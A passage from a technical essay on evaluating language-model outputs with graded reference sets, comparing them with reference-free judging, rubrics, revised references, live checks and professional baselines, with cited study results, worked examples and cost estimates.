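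When the number of judgments is fixed, using more prompts may improve a ranking of models more than adding references for each prompt. Gao and colleagues held the number of judgments constant and found that rankings got worse as they made more comparisons per prompt on fewer prompts. If the same holds for graded sets, 3,000 prompts with one reference each would rank models better than 750 prompts with four. Both designs need 3,000 references, so using four per prompt wouldn't save any grading. This applies only to ranking models, because an evaluator judging one particular reply can't replace its references with other prompts.

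### What carries over to graded sets

References that are much better or much worse than the candidates will separate few of them, whether or not somebody has graded them. A graded set has an advantage here because it can cover several levels at once. If the references divide the candidates into places, and $p_i$ is the share of candidates in place $i$, the share of pairs that the set separates is about

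$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

| References | Share of candidates in each place, best first | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the middle | 50%, 50% | 50% |
| One, very strong | 10%, 90% | 18% |
| Four, well spread | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 80% |
| Four, mostly too weak | 80%, 20%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 32% |

These figures assume a consistent judge, and a real one would make errors at every boundary. They still show that four references are less informative than one well-chosen reference if most candidates beat all four. As with anchors, an evaluator could run a pilot with a few prompts and candidates, and replace any reference that nearly all candidates beat or nearly all lose to.

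A longer list of references need not require many more comparisons. Xu and colleagues place a new model on a leaderboard by choosing each opponent based on the results so far, which takes about five opponents for a leaderboard of 20. Similarly, a judge could place a candidate among 15 sorted references in four comparisons by starting in the middle and halving the list each time. A wrong verdict at the start would put the candidate in the wrong half of the list, so this method suits strong judges better.

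Other results from the anchor study don't transfer to graded sets. A middling model writes some excellent responses and some terrible ones, so an anchor's quality varies from prompt to prompt, while a graded set can include a middling response to every prompt. The anchors also had no grades, so the study can't show how much harm a wrong grade does. Finally, the study ranked models over hundreds of prompts, whereas scoring a single response relies on only a few comparisons.

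A strong reference can also be the right choice even when it doesn't help rank the models. If a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot's advice is as good as a specialist's, it should compare the two, even if every chatbot loses.

### When the candidates outgrow the set

As models improve, a reference set that is well spread today will become too weak, and the candidates will tie at the top. The anchor study likewise notes that the best anchor gets stronger as the models under comparison do.

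The remedy is to add stronger references, but this changes what the scores mean. Suppose a reliable judge would put ten notes to the neighbour in this order, best first:

$$E,\ N,\ F,\ M,\ A,\ L,\ B,\ K,\ C,\ D$$

K and L are candidates from older models, and M and N are candidates from new ones. The original references are A, B, C and D. When M and N tie, the evaluator adds E and F and drops C and D. The scores are wins minus losses:

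| Candidate | Score on the old set (A, B, C, D) | Score on the new set (E, F, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | −4 |
| L | +2 | −2 |
| M | +4 | 0 |
| N | +4 | +2 |

The new set separates M from N. But if the evaluator published L's score of +2 on the old set and then M's score of 0 on the new one, readers would think that models had got worse. Translation researchers have had this problem for years. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) gives the example of an English–Finnish system whose translations scored 22.04 with one reference, while the same translations scored 25.25 with two.

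The simplest solution is to score the old candidates on the new set as well, which gives the second column of the table. The evaluator must have stored the old responses and must use the same judge throughout. For live prompts, the evaluator also needs the tool outputs from the day of each response. Because A and B are in both sets, the evaluator can reuse the verdicts against them and compare the old candidates only with E and F. For 20 old models and 750 prompts, that is 30,000 comparisons, or 60,000 if each is run in both orders.

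If the old responses no longer exist, the evaluator can still use stored verdicts to compare responses. L lost to reference A and N beat it, so N is probably better than L. This inference requires a consistent judge, and it is safer when averaged over many prompts than when applied to one note. It also requires a separate record of each verdict, because a total of +2 doesn't show which reference L lost to.

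Renewing the references causes two other problems. First, without C and D, the evaluator can't use the set to tell a curt note from a threat, and should keep at least one bad reference if such failures still matter. Second, if A had a 9 out of 10 and E is much better, the scale has little room for E. The graders would have to lower A's grade, and a 9 would then mean something different from one year to the next.

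### Good, bad or both as examples

The choice of responses may matter less when a judge reads them only as examples of the scale. In their experiment with scored examples, Lail and Markham showed GPT-5.4 not only a good or a bad one but also one of each, and one from a different kind of task, such as a safety question before a maths problem. The table shows the judge's accuracy in each case:

| Example | One score per response | Average of eight scores |
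|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From a different kind of task | 72.4% | 81.7% |

Showing both a good and a bad example did no better than showing the bad one alone, and all the differences between kinds of example are within the margin of error. An example from a different kind of task worked as well as a good example from the same kind of task, which suggests the judge learned something general about how to use the scale.

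Adding the bad example cost little but was hard to justify. With eight scores per response, it raised the cost from 5.0 to 5.6 times that of the basic method, for a gain of 0.2 points. Adding one sentence about what to look for in that kind of task instead brought the cost to 5.3 times that of the basic method and raised accuracy to 83.6%.

These results come from a weak form of graded set, because the judge model scored the examples itself, in a single attempt, so they gave it no information about what people value. Human-graded responses would provide that information, and the choice of responses could then have a larger effect on the judge's accuracy, either improving or reducing it.

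### More references or better ones

Researchers in machine translation have studied number and quality for longer than anyone else, mostly with metrics that match words. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, started with the original references for an English–German test and commissioned a second set of translations. They then had linguists paraphrase both sets, changing as much as possible while keeping the meaning. People rated how accurately each set conveyed the source, and the researchers checked how well BLEU ranked 22 translation systems with each:

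| References | Accuracy rating out of 100 | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |
| All four at once | Not applicable | 0.75 |

One paraphrase did better than all four references together, though by only about five pairs of systems out of 231. The ratings didn't predict which references would work best, since the paraphrases had lower ratings than the translations they came from. The kind of reference mattered because human translators tend to follow the word order of the source, as translation software does, so BLEU gave credit for stock phrases such as "he said". The paraphrases shared few of these phrases with the systems' output, so the remaining matches were more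 often about content, such as the magnitude of an earthquake.

The effect was clearest for three systems that people had rated 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8. With the original references, BLEU gave the lowest-rated system the highest score, but with the paraphrases it ranked all three in the same order as people had.

Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, added paraphrases to the existing references instead of replacing them. This generally improved BLEU, and the paraphrases' variety helped more than their accuracy, but the gains were small even with human paraphrases.

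Later work found more benefit from larger sets. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, used four English–Czech references of increasing quality, from an ordinary translation agency's to one by academics who study translation. On individual sentences, the agreement between six metrics and people averaged a tau of 0.129 with the worst reference, 0.154 with the third and 0.147 with the academics' version, which was the most expensive. The academics had restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which made matches harder to find. Using all four references raised the average to 0.166, and in a larger pool the gains levelled off at about seven references.

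The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems, where averaging over many sentences already evens out the oddities of a single reference. Zouhar and Bojar looked at single sentences, where only more references can do that. *Towards Multiple References Era* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also found that more references helped fairly steadily on single sentences. For whole systems, however, the two trained metrics got worse on one language pair as references were added, and on another after about six to ten references. Several references per prompt are therefore most useful for judging individual responses, where an evaluator can't compensate by adding more prompts.

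Zouhar and Bojar also found that editing helps bad references most. When professionals revised the worst reference, the average tau rose by 0.025, compared with 0.002 when they revised the academics' version. The worst reference was largely an edited copy of one tested system's output, which suggests that taking references from the models under evaluation is risky.

It is uncertain how far this applies to graded sets, because all these references were meant to be good and a judge that compares quality doesn't depend on shared phrases. In tests of LINKAGE, no list length or mixture of grades was consistently best either.

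### Leaked references

Developers train models on text from the web, so a published reference set may end up in the training data. Zeng and colleagues imitated this by training a Japanese–Chinese translation model on the test set itself. They scored it before and after, with the original reference and with a set of references that GPT-3.5 had written:

| Metric | References | Before | After | Gain |
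|---|---|---|---|---|
| A version of BLEU | Original | 27.05 | 35.86 | 8.81 |
| A version of BLEU | Several | 52.76 | 53.08 | 0.32 |
| BLEURT | Original | 69.18 | 71.70 | 2.52 |
| BLEURT | Several | 74.41 | 75.73 | 1.32 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that multiple references greatly reduce the effect of a leak on word-matching metrics. But the model had trained on only the original reference. If all the references had leaked, having more of them might not have helped. The protection probably came as much from adding references the model hadn't trained on as from having more of them.

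A judge is likely to behave more like BLEURT than BLEU, because BLEURT compares meaning. A model that has memorised note A can reproduce it, tie with A and beat B, C and D, even if its own note would have been worse. New references don't solve this, because the memorised note is still good and will do well against them too.

Published grades add to the problem because they show developers what the graders rewarded on each prompt. An evaluator can release only a few sample responses and grades and keep the rest private, but outsiders then can't check whether the grades are fair. Using new prompts is a more reliable protection, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones unless the old models also answer the new prompts. Stored responses to the old prompts can't replace those answers, and some of the old models may no longer be available.

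## How the method compares with rubrics, live checks and other alternatives

A graded reference set takes work to collect, renew and keep private, so it is worth using only if it does better than simpler methods on the prompts it is meant for.

### Judging without a reference

Reference-free judging is the cheapest alternative, and it has no references to leak or go out of date. However, the judge can rely only on its own knowledge.

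Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested LLM judges in three languages. They first measured how much each judge knew about the task it would evaluate. Then they had the judges mark answers as correct or incorrect, with and without a reference, and varied the reference's position in the prompt. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, though the typical figure was lower, and human labels on a subset showed that the changes were generally right. They recommend testing a judge on a sample that has references before relying on it without them.

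Judges can also reject correct answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with computed answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it had no way to check the statistics. Its kappa was 0.56. An evaluator therefore can't make up for missing references just by telling the judge to be stricter.

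The reliability of judges that work without reference answers also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) found that such judges were unreliable at spotting safety problems in financial advice but better at spotting overt harm such as violence. Judges can probably recognise violence from the text alone, but bad financial advice can read just like good advice.

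The best current judges have less need of a reference answer. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested judges on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, where the judge has to pick the correct one. With reasoning but no reference, Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly 94.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 93.1%. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6's accuracy was 84.4%. Leading models can mostly solve these questions, though, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were much less reliable on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

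Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which are cheap judges that return probabilities for fixed options without writing text. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference per prompt for them. With these references, eleven of the models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about as well as the expensive judges. The saving is largest when many candidates answer the same prompt. With 16 candidates, one reference and 16 calls to the decision model Jev cost about half a cent per prompt, compared with 8 cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

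The same kind of reference hurt results on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses and many prompts have no single correct answer. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the reference than with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. On prompts that test precise instruction-following, the small model Kev-4B scored 28% with the reference, barely better than guessing, and 50% with the checklist. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) likewise concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and hurts when it gives one of many.

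### How rubrics work

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of smaller ones. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, includes a question about the role of the molecule ATP in muscle contraction. According to the official answer, ATP supplies the energy to separate the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. A language model turned this answer into three criteria:

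1. ATP supplies energy for the process.
2. The response mentions the separation of the cross-bridges.
3. The response names actin and myosin.

For each criterion, the judge returns a yes or no and cites the passage that supports its verdict. In general, if criterion $i$ is worth $w_i$ points and $m_i$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

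*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also derives rubrics from reference answers, but uses the scores to train models. Experts can write the criteria instead, as physicians did for HealthBench. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a judge answering yes-or-no questions doesn't have to compare whole responses or decide what a 7 out of 10 means.

Small criteria can miss errors in how the facts fit together. A response that says "ATP supplies the energy that stops the cross-bridges between actin and myosin from separating" arguably meets all three criteria, yet gets the process backwards. A judge that also had the official answer would be more likely to catch the error.

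*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested what grading criteria add to an official answer. Six judges graded the same answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams under three conditions. The table shows their intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges.

| What the judge received | Intraclass correlation |
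|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing both the criteria and the official answer made the judges disagree more and raised the scores by 7.4% of full marks. No people graded the answers, so the study shows that the judges agreed with each other but not whether they were right. Also, only five of the 12 questions had answers that differed much in quality.

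Lin's other results are more relevant to open prompts. For six further questions, mostly free writing, the exam boards had published at most a reference answer. The judges gave nearly every answer to these questions the same mark, with a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 on the other questions. Graded examples of weaker responses might have shown the judges what deserves a lower mark. But all the answers came from two models at three settings each, so they may have been about equally good.

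### RAND's test of five rubric methods

An evaluator who has a rubric still has to decide how the judge should apply it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- *Single rubric.* The judge reads the whole rubric and gives a score in one call.
- *Metaprompting.* A model first rewrites the rubric to make it more detailed and structured.
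- *List of items.* The judge checks each item in a separate call, and the evaluator adds up the results.
- *Criteria decomposition.* A model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program sets their weights.
- *Prompt optimisation.* A program called DSPy searches for the instructions and examples that work best.

The researchers tested the methods on four expert-graded benchmarks: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about specialist biology, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts' (lower is better), rescaled so that the benchmarks are comparable.

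| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | Not tested | Not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best every time. The list of items helped some weaker judges, and on the biology answers it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria at once. All the judges are now old, so the list may help newer ones even less.

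The study's main finding is that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baseline judges also used a single rubric but were weaker models, so the reduction mostly shows the benefit of a better judge and is weak evidence about rubric methods. The differences between the rows of the table are better evidence.

The study's closest test of graded responses is prompt optimisation, which drew its examples from responses that one model wrote to match a target score and another model graded. With GPT-4.1, it did worse than the single rubric on every benchmark, though only slightly on biology. Dev and colleagues think it may have fitted the artificial examples too closely. The optimiser also changed the instructions, so the examples may not be the cause, but the result is a reason to be wary of using model-written responses with model-assigned grades.

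GPT-4.1 with a single rubric also did at least as well as non-experts. Its error on the essays was 3 percentage points lower than three administrative assistants' error, and on the biology answers it did about as well as three research assistants. Each assistant cost $300 to grade 47 essays, while GPT-4.1 cost $0.19. These figures exclude the cost of writing the rubric, which is needed whether a person or a model does the grading.

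### Rubrics and graded responses compared

The notes to the neighbour show what each method can miss. Suppose an annotator writes a rubric worth 10 points and applies it to the four graded notes and to candidate P, a polite note that names the hour and proposes trying quiet hours for a week:

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks kindly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
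| Names the hour | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaves a way to reply | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes no threat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The rubric ranks the four notes in the same order as the grades, and it also shows the reasons. Anyone can see why B lost five points and argue that the hour should count for less. With only the grades 9, 6, 4 and 1, a judge has to infer what the grader valued, and may attribute A's top grade to its length.

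But P gets no credit for proposing a trial because the annotator hadn't thought of it, even though a reader might value the proposal more than a phone number. A judge comparing P with A could notice the proposal and decide that the notes are equally good. The annotator could add a criterion such as "proposes a reasonable compromise", but probably only after seeing a note like P.

Some researchers write rubrics from responses. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a model compare pairs of responses and add criteria to the rubric based on what it finds. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that rubrics based on the differences between responses worked much better than rubrics written from the prompt alone. An expert could do the same with graded responses by writing down what separates a response graded 9 from one graded 6.

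The case for rubrics is strongest when somebody has to justify the result. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews ways of grading legal answers and prefers rubrics because an outsider can check the standard, how the grader applied it, and the final decision. German examination law requires examiners to give the essential reasons for a grade. It also forbids them to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong just because it differs from the expected one. Grading with a rubric can break this rule as easily as grading against a gold answer if all the rubric's criteria come from one solution. Nagl found no tests of automatic graders on defensible alternatives.

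Human graders with only a model solution also disagree widely. In one study that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 German mock exams using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.5 points apart on average. Nagl also cites evidence that rubrics make human graders more consistent, especially when the rubrics come with example answers or training.

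No study seems to have compared rubrics directly with graded reference sets. The nearest evidence compares rubrics with pairwise judging. In a legal study that Nagl describes, comparing answers in pairs recovered their order of quality better than rubric scores did. In Subramanian's tests, checklists helped mainly the weaker decision models. Among the five strongest, a checklist was clearly better than pairwise judging for only one model, on one benchmark. If a good judge can already pick the better response, a checklist may add little information. However, these pairwise tests compared two candidates, which isn't quite the same as comparing a candidate with a stored, graded response.

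Neither method fixes a judge that misreads a response. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 of Jev's errors on HealthBench. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. A panel of judges would therefore miss many errors even with an excellent rubric.

### References adapted to the candidate

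Another approach makes a new reference for each candidate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REVISEVAL*, do this in two steps:

1. A model improves the candidate, or leaves it unchanged if it is already good enough.
2. A judge compares the candidate with the improved version.

In one example, a candidate response converts 15 °C to 77 °F. The revision corrects this to 59 °F, so the judge can see the error. In pairwise judging, the model revises one of the two responses, chosen at random, and uses the other as guidance.

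The method is designed for open prompts, where a good reference may be too different from the candidate to help in judging it. One task was to finish a story about a child eating an apple. In the human reference, the child chokes and then recovers, while in the candidate the child drops some apples. Comparing the plots does little to show which ending is better written. A revised version of the candidate is a more useful reference because it keeps the plot and fixes the sentences.

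The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with people in pairwise judging:

| Test | No reference | GPT-4's own answer | Revised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |

Using GPT-4's own answer as the reference made its judgments worse on AlpacaFarm, which contains varied open requests. On LLMBar, which tests whether responses follow exact instructions, the independent answer did slightly better than the revision. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those instructions often have one ideal response. For story endings, the tau with human ratings was 0.24 without a reference. A human-written reference lowered it to 0.18, and a revision raised it only to 0.25.

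Zhang and colleagues also tried using several references. They made five revisions, each focused on one quality such as accuracy or depth, and took a majority vote. GPT-4's accuracy on MT-Bench rose from 83.0% to 84.1%, a gain of about 14 of 1,284 comparisons. The gain is small, but it suggests references can help by showing different qualities as well as different levels of quality.

The main risk is that the revision keeps the candidate's error. If the reviser doesn't notice that 77 °F is wrong, the reference will also contain 77 °F, and the candidate will match it. Zhang and colleagues argue that models usually remove errors when they revise, and that in pairwise judging a surviving error would leave the judge no worse off than having no reference. The second claim seems optimistic, since Krumdick and colleagues found that judges did much worse with a wrong reference than with none.

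*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) gives more recent evidence of this danger. It tested whether judges could tell if an agent had passed the right values to a tool. When the researchers changed a correct value in the reference to a wrong one, the share of correct values that four judges accepted fell by 15 to 57 percentage points on two benchmarks. The paper's method, which derives the reference from the full history of the task, did better than REVISEVAL on average.

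Revised references also provide no common scale. If the reviser improves a mediocre candidate only a little and a good one a lot, the mediocre candidate could look closer to its reference and receive the higher score. A graded set avoids this because the judge compares every candidate with the same responses.

### Live checks and one professional's work

A live check like LiveSearch's is hard to improve on when the answer is a published value. A graded set is then useful only for what the check can't verify.

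For larger tasks, an evaluator can compare a candidate with one professional's finished work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often evaluators consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

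The human work gives these numbers a practical meaning that a score of 7 out of 10 lacks. It also stays the same as models improve, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is easy to interpret. But comparing agents with one professional doesn't show whether another professional would have done better. An agent that nearly matched the professional also gets the same result as one that delivered an empty folder. This was a serious limitation in 2025, when even the best agent failed 97.5% of the projects and the results barely distinguished it from the others.

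Adding several weaker attempts, as in a graded set, would show whether failed responses were improving. But someone would have to grade those attempts, which is slow when each is a complete design or report.

### What 500 prompts would cost

The cost depends mostly on expert time. The following estimate uses these assumptions:

- An expert costs $100 an hour.
- Writing an answer takes an hour, as it did for the finance questions in *No Free Labels*, and a second expert spends 15 minutes checking it.
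- Writing a rubric takes 45 minutes, and checking it takes 15.
- Reading and grading one response takes ten minutes.
- A prompt has 500 tokens and a response has 1,500. Models cost $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, which is the list price Subramanian uses for GPT-5.6.

| Material for 500 prompts | Expert time per prompt | Total expert time | Cost of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
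| One expert answer | 75 minutes | 625 hours | $62,500 |
| Expert rubric | 60 minutes | 500 hours | $50,000 |
| Five graded responses, one grader | 50 minutes | 417 hours | $41,700 |
| Five graded responses, two graders | 100 minutes | 833 hours | $83,300 |

Generating the 2,500 responses adds only about $48. The graded set is the cheapest option with one grader, but experts disagree too often for one grade to be reliable. Adding a second grader makes it the most expensive. The two-grader set would cost less than the expert answers if grading a response took under seven and a half minutes, and less than the rubrics if it took under six.

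Scoring a new model costs little by comparison. If the judge writes 300 tokens per verdict, scoring all 500 responses costs about $5 with the expert answers and $4 with a 300-token rubric. With the graded set, it costs about $11 if the judge reads the five responses together and $53 if it compares the candidate response with each one in both orders. A judge that reasons at length would cost more in every case.

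The evaluator could also skip the references and have experts grade the candidates. Under the same assumptions, two experts would cost $16,700 per model, so a graded set costs the same as grading five models by hand and saves money from the sixth model on. An evaluator comparing only three models would spend less by having experts grade them directly.

### Which method suits which prompt

Many evaluations will need more than one method. A medical benchmark, for instance, might use gold answers for drug doses and a rubric for the rest of the advice. This table's recommendations for graded sets are the least certain, because nobody has tested graded sets against the alternatives on the same prompts.

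| Type of prompt or question | Method to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation or fixed fact with one correct answer | One verified gold answer | Weaker responses add nothing once the answer is known, and a judge can recognise different wordings |
| Question with a few correct answers | A complete list of accepted answers | Every answer on the list is equally correct |
| Current price, score or schedule | A live check | The value can change within a day |
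| Recommendation based on current data | A live check, then a rubric or graded responses stored with their tool outputs | Code can check the facts but not the advice |
| Expert advice with points that it must include | An expert rubric, with graded examples if possible | Experts can state the requirements and readers can challenge them |
| Expert question with several defensible answers | Graded responses with every expert's grade | One answer or one list of criteria could penalise a valid approach |
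| Letter, story or other open request | Graded responses | Good responses can have qualities that nobody listed |
| Request that could lead to violent or other overtly harmful content | Reference-free judging, tested on a sample with human labels | Overt harm is easier to recognise without a reference |
| Whether a model can match a professional | One professional's work | The comparison answers the question directly |
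| Ranking a few models once | Human grading of the models' own responses | A graded set would cost more than it saves |
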